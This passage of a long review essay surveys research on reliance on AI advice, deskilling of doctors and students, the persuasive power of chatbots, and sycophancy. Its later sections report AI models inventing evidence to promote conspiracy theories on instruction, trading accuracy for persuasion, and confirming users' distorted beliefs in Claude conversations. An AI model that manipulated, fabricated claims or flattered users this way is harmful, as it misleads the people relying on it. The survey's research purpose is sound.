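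Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. They also consider it broader than automation bias, because cognitive surrender is a general disposition to depend on AI, while automation bias refers to particular errors of omission and commission.

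The 79.8% figure exaggerates how much the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed it would have failed anyway. The second experiment gives a better estimate. People who used the chatbot at least twice and had no time limit got 20.4% of the puzzles right when it was faulty, while participants got 46.9% right on a puzzle they had to solve without it. If these users were otherwise typical of the participants, the faulty chatbot lowered their success rate by about 26 percentage points.

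The word "surrender" also describes a state of mind the experiments didn't observe. Shaw and Nave counted every wrong answer that matched the chatbot's as surrender, and every successful correction as offloading, so someone who thought hard and was persuaded by the chatbot's explanation counts as having surrendered. Participants had good reason to trust the chatbot, since few people would expect it to get half of a set of short puzzles wrong.

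In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. This raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, and they followed correct advice slightly more often. They still got only 45.5% right when the chatbot was faulty, while people with the same incentives but no chatbot got 64.2% right. Feedback might do more over months than over seven puzzles. But people rarely get immediate feedback on the questions where they most need an independent check, such as why a war began.

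People given 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 74.6% among people with no time limit. Given Parasuraman and Manzey's account, one might have expected hurried people to follow more of it. The time limit did make people worse at replacing wrong advice with the right answer.

People's confidence was little help in spotting wrong advice. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were on average 77.0% confident in their answers, compared with 65.3% for those without it, and the chatbot group's confidence did not fall significantly as the number of faulty answers rose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), a related experiment, found this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants were rewarded for accuracy. A person who says "I don't know" may look for another source, so an AI that makes people less willing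 to say it could weaken independent checks even before anyone's skills decline.

### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite error and reject correct advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model scored higher on its own than the doctors did with its help. Some doctors may have rejected its correct suggestions, or they may have been inexperienced with it and asked questions too vague to get its best answers.

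Clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* sometimes accepted wrong AI advice and sometimes rejected correct advice. They reached the right diagnosis in 62.5% of cases when the AI system suggested it and in 40.0% when the system was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, about a third of participants used the chatbot once or never, so they avoided its errors but gained little from its correct answers.

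Both errors matter for how well a person and an AI do together. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. The user wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct answers and repairs a share *c* of its errors. The accuracy of the two together is then

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term counts the correct answers that the user accepts, and the second counts the errors that the user corrects. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the user overrides 5% of its correct answers and corrects 30% of its errors. The first term is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 and the second is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030, so the joint accuracy is 0.885. Someone who accepted every answer would score 0.90, so the user does worse despite correcting some of the errors.

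Checking an AI's answers improves accuracy only if the user corrects more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. This requires (1 − *a*)*c* to be greater than *af*, where *a* is the share of answers the AI gets right, *c* is the share of wrong answers the user corrects, and *f* is the share of right answers the user spoils. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the user must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, the user must be more than 99 times as likely, which is impossible for someone who spoils 5% of right answers, even if they correct every error.

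The table below applies the formula to rough values for *f* and *c* from Shaw and Nave's experiments. The values for *c* are upper limits, because some people who rejected a wrong answer replaced it with another wrong one.

| Users who consulted the chatbot | *f* | *c*, at most | Joint accuracy with an AI that is right 90% of the time | Checking helps only if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
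| First experiment | 0.073 | 0.202 | 0.85 | 73% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 0.124 | 0.200 | 0.81 | 62% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 0.078 | 0.423 | 0.87 | 84% |

These users improved on the chatbot because it was right on only about half of the puzzles. If they had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, their checking would have made the results worse. The table is only a rough guide, since people would probably override a better AI less often. But it suggests that telling everyone to "be more critical" is unhelpful, because that would probably increase *f* along with *c*. Incentives and feedback did better because they helped people tell good advice from bad.

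### Sensible for one person, costly for everyone

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice. The formula also implies this, and Hardwig would agree. Problems arise when everyone follows this reasoning with the same AI.

Suppose 100 doctors ask a model the same 1,000 questions and it gets 900 right. If they all defer to it, each doctor also gets 900 right. But they all make the same 100 errors, and nothing in their answers shows which are wrong.

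If each doctor instead checks as in the worked example, overriding 5% of correct answers and repairing 30% of errors, each gets only 885 right, but the doctors no longer all agree. About 30 of them give the correct answer to each question the model got wrong, while only about five mistakenly object to each answer it got right. A medical association that reopened every question on which at least 15 doctors objected would find nearly all of the model's errors and raise hardly any false alarms. This would benefit the profession more than the 15 correct answers each doctor lost by checking.

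Comparing the doctors' answers helps only if they judge independently. If they all learned from the same textbook, they may all catch the same 30 errors and miss the same 70, which no comparison would reveal. Somebody also has to collect the doctors' objections, but even a good medical association can't do that if every doctor defers to the AI and raises none.

No single doctor has much reason to provide this check. Checking takes time and slightly worsens the doctor's own record, while most of the benefit goes to other doctors' patients. Economists call this a public goods problem. A town can therefore move from routine AI mediation to depending on AI with no independent check, even if nobody is lazy or gullible.

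### Fluent answers in place of evaluation

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that something is lost even when AI advice is right, a loss that experiments with planted errors cannot detect. They use the term "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it.

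They trace the condition to the move from search engines to generative models. A search engine returns several documents, and the reader has to compare them and decide which to believe. A chatbot merges the sources into one answer, often without showing where they disagreed. The reader relies instead on cues that work fairly well between people, such as fluency and confidence. Jurors in a mock trial, for instance, found confident witnesses more credible. A person who speaks fluently about heart drugs has probably studied them, but a model can be equally fluent whether its answer is right or wrong.

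Quattrociocchi and colleagues insist that this is different from automation bias. They argue that saying people trust a machine too much assumes the machine is the kind of thing that could deserve trust, and that a language model isn't, because it has no way to form, test or revise beliefs. This reason is weak, because the computer in Skitka's flight simulator had no beliefs either, and it still makes sense to say that the students relied on it too much. The claim that models have no way at all to form, test or revise beliefs is also much stronger than the argument about their users requires.

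Automation bias is a mistake about how far to rely on a machine, so it would do no harm if the machine were always right. Epistemia would remain, because it concerns whether anyone still evaluates the answers. A doctor who accepts a correct answer about a heart drug without knowing why it is correct has made no error that Qazi's trial could detect. But if the next version of the model gives a different answer, the doctor has no grounds for preferring either one.

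Hardwig would reply that patients also evaluate the cardiologist rather than the cardiologist's claims. Epistemia is therefore worrying only if people stop evaluating the source too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that this happens, but their argument is conceptual, not experimental. Shaw and Nave's results support them in part. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong, as one would expect if they were judging answers by how they sounded. But the answers they felt surer of were still somewhat more likely to be correct. A more direct test would be to give people only correct answers, some from a chatbot and some from documents they had to compare, and then ask them what evidence would change their minds.

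## Do people lose the skills they hand over to AI?

Doctors who follow a chatbot's planted errors might still diagnose well with the computer switched off. Premise 3 of the argument makes a stronger claim, which is that people who stop checking lose the ability to check, and that newcomers never acquire it. Someone may do badly without AI for different reasons:

- Decay. They had the skill, stopped practising it, and became worse at it.
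- Missed learning. They relied on AI from the start and never acquired the skill.
- Reduced effort. They have the skill but don't use it while the AI is there.

In the imaginary town, a pharmacist who has merely stopped trying could go back to using the handbook tomorrow, while one whose skill has decayed might need a few weeks of practice. But if the younger pharmacists never learned to use the handbook, someone has to teach them, and the people who could may have retired.

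### Experienced doctors without their AI

The most direct test of whether skills decay comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors sometimes worked without it.

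Before the AI arrived, the 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All of them had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that busier doctors may have been more tired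 or had less time. He also questions whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A record of how long each doctor spent looking might have helped to settle this, but Budzyń and colleagues did not have one.

The results from the days with AI could reflect either lost skill or a heavier workload. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials overstate the benefit of AI because they compare it with doctors whose skills AI has already weakened. But a heavier workload would also lower detection rates both with and without AI.

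*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies done by 13 doctors in Norway before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination, because several doctors with low rates did far fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group. They suggest that the effect found in Poland may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

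The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss, though. At the pessimistic end of its 95% confidence interval, the experienced doctors' rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) reports on a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. Detection rates in the other rooms didn't decline, and doctors who had started with high rates continued to improve. The study covered 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), and was not randomised. Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may improve naturally over such a long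 time, which could hide some loss of skill.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* classifies before-and-after comparisons like the Polish one as a "signal", which can suggest a hypothesis but not establish it. That seems right. Experienced doctors who are used to having help may look less carefully for a while, but none of these three studies shows that they permanently lose the ability to find a growth.

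### Skills that never form

The evidence on missed learning is stronger because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with about 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such experiments, summarises the results. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. Other students used a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints rather than solutions. They did 127% better on the practice problems, and their exam results showed no statistically detectable loss.

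Practice scores rose steeply with both versions, so a teacher who saw only those scores couldn't have told which students were learning less, and the students may not have known either. The experiment lasted one semester, so it can't show whether those who fell behind would have caught up.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. The developers then took a quiz. According to Engineer's Codex, a website about software engineering, there were 52 developers, and those with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale. They finished the tasks in a median of about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 minutes for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. The quiz gap was largest on debugging (finding and fixing errors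 in code), a skill developers also need to catch an AI's mistakes.

This trial was small and covered only one library. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found that developers who used the AI to understand the code tended to learn more than those who had it do the work. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

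Most of these tests take place soon after people lose access to the AI. In Barcaui (2025), another experiment in Fan's review, 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied by traditional means.

The results are mixed. In an experiment with 211 people by Contractor and Reyes (2026), those who had an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they had to work alone. This matches the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's developers, but both findings are weaker because people chose how to use the AI.

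The experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* are larger but much shorter. In the second, 585 adults worked on fraction problems, about half of them with a chatbot that would give the solution if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning. On the last three problems, the people who had used it solved 71%, compared with 77% for those who never had it. They also skipped more problems, 10% rather than 7%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

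An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%. The researchers had excluded anyone who couldn't solve at least three of the practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but not from the group with AI, where the chatbot had given them the answers. The second experiment corrected this by testing participants before any of them had AI.

The experiment mostly shows missed practice and reduced effort, since the participants didn't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The people without AI had spent that time practising and saw the correct answer whenever they made a mistake, while many of those with AI had not practised. Some may also have stopped trying when they lost the chatbot, because their pay didn't depend on getting anything right.

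### Less effort while the AI is there

The best evidence on effort comes from ordinary homework. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, with graph problems, which require the student to read a plot and move objects on the screen.

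After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on word problems relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, this relative time fell by 31.3% among high-school students, 26.9% among college students and 9.0% among middle-school students, while the researchers detected no change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. It also did not change in supervised college placement tests, which suggests that students had not simply become faster at word problems.

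Rismanchian and colleagues also looked at what students remembered. In the supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, about 64% would after this drop. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

That rise is good evidence that students use AI when nobody is watching. It is weaker evidence about why the supervised results got worse. School closures during the pandemic, for example, could have set back word problems more than graphs. Rismanchian and colleagues inferred the use of AI from the timing and the type of problem, without observing it. The homework and the tests come from separate sets of records, so we can't tell whether the students who hurried were the ones who forgot. The estimate for the tests is also imprecise because it rests on 6,698 answers, and the true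 fall in the odds could plausibly be anything from 2% to 44%.

Other researchers have tried to observe the effort more directly. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when an AI was also looking for polyps. Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked 117 people writing essays and found that those using ChatGPT wrote better essays but monitored their own work less, which the researchers call "metacognitive laziness". They detected no difference in how much the groups had learned.

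Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in themselves reported more. People may misjudge how hard they are thinking. They may also trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little thought anyway, so the survey can't show that trust in AI made workers think less critically.

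Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) measured electrical activity in the brains of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. Connectivity between brain regions was weakest in the ChatGPT group. The experiment can't establish that ChatGPT damages thinking, though it got a great deal of attention as a sign that it does. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* lists the study among those with small samples. A larger sample would not have solved the problem, because weaker connectivity while people use ChatGPT doesn't show that they have become less able to think without it.

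### Calculators, satnavs and tutors

People have handed over skills before with little regret. Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that calculators did not hinder students from developing mathematical skills, and that their skills improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. Drivers who follow a satnav may be worse at finding their own way, but this usually leads only to an occasional detour.

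Calculators and satnavs leave most of the checking to the user. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, but the user still has to decide what to add up and whether the result makes sense. A satnav can be wrong, but the driver finds out on arriving at the wrong place. A chatbot can choose the method, do the sum and tell the user that the result makes sense. If it gives a wrong answer about the causes of a war, the user doesn't find out the way a driver does.

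Fan argues that education adapted to earlier machines by moving pupils on to harder thinking that the machines couldn't do, but that AI now does some of that thinking too. The AI company Anthropic classified 574,740 conversations that students had with its chatbot Claude, and found that the mental tasks students most often handed over were creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%). In nearly half of the conversations, students gave an instruction and took the output with little further engagement. These figures don't show whether the students learned less, because Anthropic had no record of what they could do on their own.

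The better objection to premise 3 is that AI can also teach. In a trial with 968 people, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had participants practise empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. These participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, although it was a retrospective study of only six doctors.

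Fan thinks it plausible that people learn when they do the work and the AI comments on it, but notes that experiments have randomly varied only the kind of AI people get, not how much of the thinking they do. More effort also isn't always better. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Students whom the AI told what to change had about three times the odds of revising their work as those it only asked to reflect, and students who got both revised most often. Beginners often didn't know how to respond when asked to reflect.

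Studies of AI in education also tend to be weak. One meta-analysis of mathematics teaching that Fan cites found a moderate benefit on average but signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. In a systematic review of 56 studies, only 21% had enough participants to meet a minimum standard. Students can also bypass a good AI tutor. Bastani's hints group used a chatbot that withheld solutions, but a student at home can get them from another chatbot in a few seconds.

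### The skills that checking requires

Losing a skill matters most for the argument if people need that skill to catch an AI's errors. To catch these errors, people must judge whether evidence supports a claim, notice problems without being warned, and ask questions that don't assume the answer. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call it an irony that people need expertise to supervise AI but relying on AI may weaken that expertise.

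None of these studies tested whether people who had relied on AI became worse at comparing sources that disagree or at deciding what to ask, which are the skills the town would need for a dispute about its own history. The closest were Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions, which tested whether people could find errors, and the colonoscopy studies, which measured whether doctors noticed a growth without a prompt. Fractions and algebra are less similar to these skills.

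There is even less evidence covering several years. The ALEKS records cover almost three years after ChatGPT's release, but they compare successive groups of students, so they can't show whether any one student's skill declined. Okumura and colleagues covered three years and found no decline, but their result applies only to detecting adenomas. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. No study described here tracked the same people's ability to judge evidence over years of relying on AI.

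Fan explains why this gap persists. AI companies have records of millions of conversations but don't know what their users could do without AI. Experimenters can test that, but rarely on more than about a thousand people. She concludes that the evidence doesn't support any claim about whole populations, whether alarming or reassuring. She proposes linking people's chat records, with their consent, to later tests without AI.

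Until someone does this, the short experiments leave the most important quantities unknown. A loss of six percentage points after fifteen minutes might vanish overnight, or it might add up over years of homework. People who did poorly when the chatbot disappeared might have recovered after an hour of practice, or if the answer had mattered to them. A short experiment could just as easily miss a real danger, since a skill that takes ten years to fade would show no decline after ten minutes.

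The evidence that newcomers fail to learn skills is therefore stronger than the evidence that experienced people forget them. Premise 3 could come true even if only newcomers are affected. The Polish doctors learned to find adenomas decades before they had an AI to help them. Even if they keep that skill until they retire, their hospitals will need successors who have it too.

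## Can AI, or those who run it, steer what people believe?

In the imaginary town, a persuasive AI could convince even a careful pharmacist not to open the handbook. Researchers have measured how persuasive chatbots are by asking people how much they agree with a statement before and after chatting with one for a few minutes.

### AI against trained persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human or AI. The best human persuaders won up to £1,000. The 56 debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international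 competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings, compared with people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
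| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI therefore moved the average rating by about 13 points, which is not the share of people who changed sides. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This coaching didn't significantly improve their results, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

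So the AI wrote far more than the human persuaders but wasn't more persuasive word for word. The rules of the experiment probably favoured it, because the humans could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. A real campaign could give its volunteers prepared answers. The human persuaders were also strangers, and a friend or family doctor might do better.

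In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence. The amounts were small, but they show that the AI could change what people did as well as what they said they believed.

### Why more claims persuade more

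An earlier study by some of the same researchers looked at what makes a model persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Tailoring the message to each person added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average, although many people had expected AI to persuade this way. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model responds, were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. A routine update can therefore make a chatbot noticeably more persuasive, whether or not the company intended it.

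The most effective instruction was to tell the model to give people plenty of facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. But it also made the model's claims less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o did this, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system designed for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

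Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that tries to produce as many supporting facts as possible may run out of good ones.

The 2026 experiments are consistent with this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, roughly one every 23 seconds, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. These are correlations between group averages, and the restriction also changed the speed and length of the AI's replies, so the results don't prove that making more claims caused the greater persuasion.

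Participants were poor at spotting errors. Their sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). The experiments with planted errors differed in that participants could have worked out the right answer to a puzzle themselves, whereas hardly anyone could check 37 claims about housing policy in 14 minutes.

### How much of the effect lasts

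A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the 2025 study still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. Five to ten months after the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the fundraising AI were no longer detectably more generous after four and a half months.

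One conversation therefore has little effect on beliefs after most of a year. But many people talk to a chatbot every day, and these experiments can't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether each conversation matters less than the one before. In ordinary life, people also hear opposing views.

Both studies also paid people to take part. Participants in the 2025 study could have stopped after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they averaged seven, so many seemed willing to talk politics with an AI once they had started. A campaign would still have to get people to start, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues think that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

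This limit applies much more to a political party than to the company behind a chatbot, whose users come to it with their own questions. The company could also try to influence them without a 14-minute debate, by leaving out an objection or choosing a more favorable example in answers to people who weren't expecting persuasion. None of these experiments tested this kind of influence.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

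Persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Conspiracy theories are hard to dispel, partly because few people who try to debunk them know the details of each one. A model can usually answer the specific evidence a believer brings up.

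In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works when the facts are still unclear. They ran one experiment with 472 people in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 people after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants' belief in their own theories fell by about 7 points more than it did for people who had chatted about something else. A plain list of known facts reduced belief less. In the Trump conversations, when little was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence than it does with older theories and more often urged people not to jump to conclusions.

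The later effects were mixed. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. The Kirk experiment had no such effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a Michigan church, though belief in conspiracies generally was about 3 points lower. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also worked on these experiments, so the results extend the original finding but don't independently replicate it.

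The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. The sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. The ordinary version had similar effects, so OpenAI's safeguards offered no protection.

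Some results are more encouraging. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below where it had started. But the researchers also told people in that conversation that the AI had misled them, and people misled by their own chatbots may never find out.

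Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the conspiracy-promoting effect from 11.9 points to 4.6 and left the debunking effect largely intact. Sometimes the model began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. It could still mislead people by citing true facts without their context.

The last experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the conspiracy in only 21% of conversations, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did so in 88% to 97%. Of those three, Claude had the lowest share of false claims (41%, compared with 89% for Gemini) and the largest effect on belief, at 23 points.

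People were more careful about what they would pass on. After the AI argued against a theory, the share who said they would post in support of it fell by 24 points. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, which was not statistically significant. If people share false beliefs less readily than they adopt them, a persuasive AI would spread errors more slowly than its effect on private belief suggests. Other people would also have fewer chances to hear the errors and object.

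### Suggestions that nobody thinks of as persuasion

An AI can also influence people who never asked for its opinion. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They also leaned towards its view in a survey afterwards.

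Two later experiments with 2,582 people found the same shift in attitudes, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports. Neither a warning about the bias beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the research, had expected a warning to protect people because warnings had worked with other kinds of misinformation.

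*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that people who write with such an assistant spend less time searching their memory for ideas and more time judging and developing the ones on the screen. They may reject a suggestion they dislike and still never think of the argument they would otherwise have made. Warning them to distrust the suggestion doesn't help much with that, because it doesn't supply the missing idea.

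An AI can sometimes change people's judgements just by stating its answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a slightly biased AI's answer, with no reasons given. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

A writing assistant may get a slant from its training text even if the company behind it didn't choose one. A user who accepts its suggestions a few words at a time has no obvious moment to ask where they came from. If millions of people use the same assistant, their views may drift in the same direction.

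### Being told that one is right

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It differs from the persuasion in the earlier experiments because it reinforces what the user already believes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with an AI. Those who got flattering advice were less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the flattering AI mentioned the other person less often. They also trusted the AI more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

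Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

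- Reality distortion potential, for example when the AI confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgement distortion potential, for example when a user keeps asking whether they are a good person and accepts the verdict.
- Action distortion potential, for example when a user has the AI write every message to a partner and sends them unchanged.

Among severe cases, reality distortion potential was the most common form, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms were rarer but occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases of all three forms together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software development. The researchers also found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own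 values in 0.018%. Some users sent a message the AI had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me".

These rates are rough. Another Claude model rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so "moderate" counted as agreement when the human said "severe". Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for two thirds of the 0.076%. The rates could also be too low, since a first filter missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases, and people who have been misled often don't know it. Two of the researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, though the results don't make the company look good.

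In most cases of reality distortion, users brought a suspicion to the AI, asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. The AI had not invented anything, but it rarely pushed back, and neither did the users. "Steering" is therefore a slightly misleading word for these conversations, because the user chose the direction and the AI failed to resist.

When users rated their conversations, they approved of those with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than average. Training models on such approval could therefore produce more such conversations, as Christiano's argument implies. The share of rated conversations that were problematic also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed or different people were leaving ratings.

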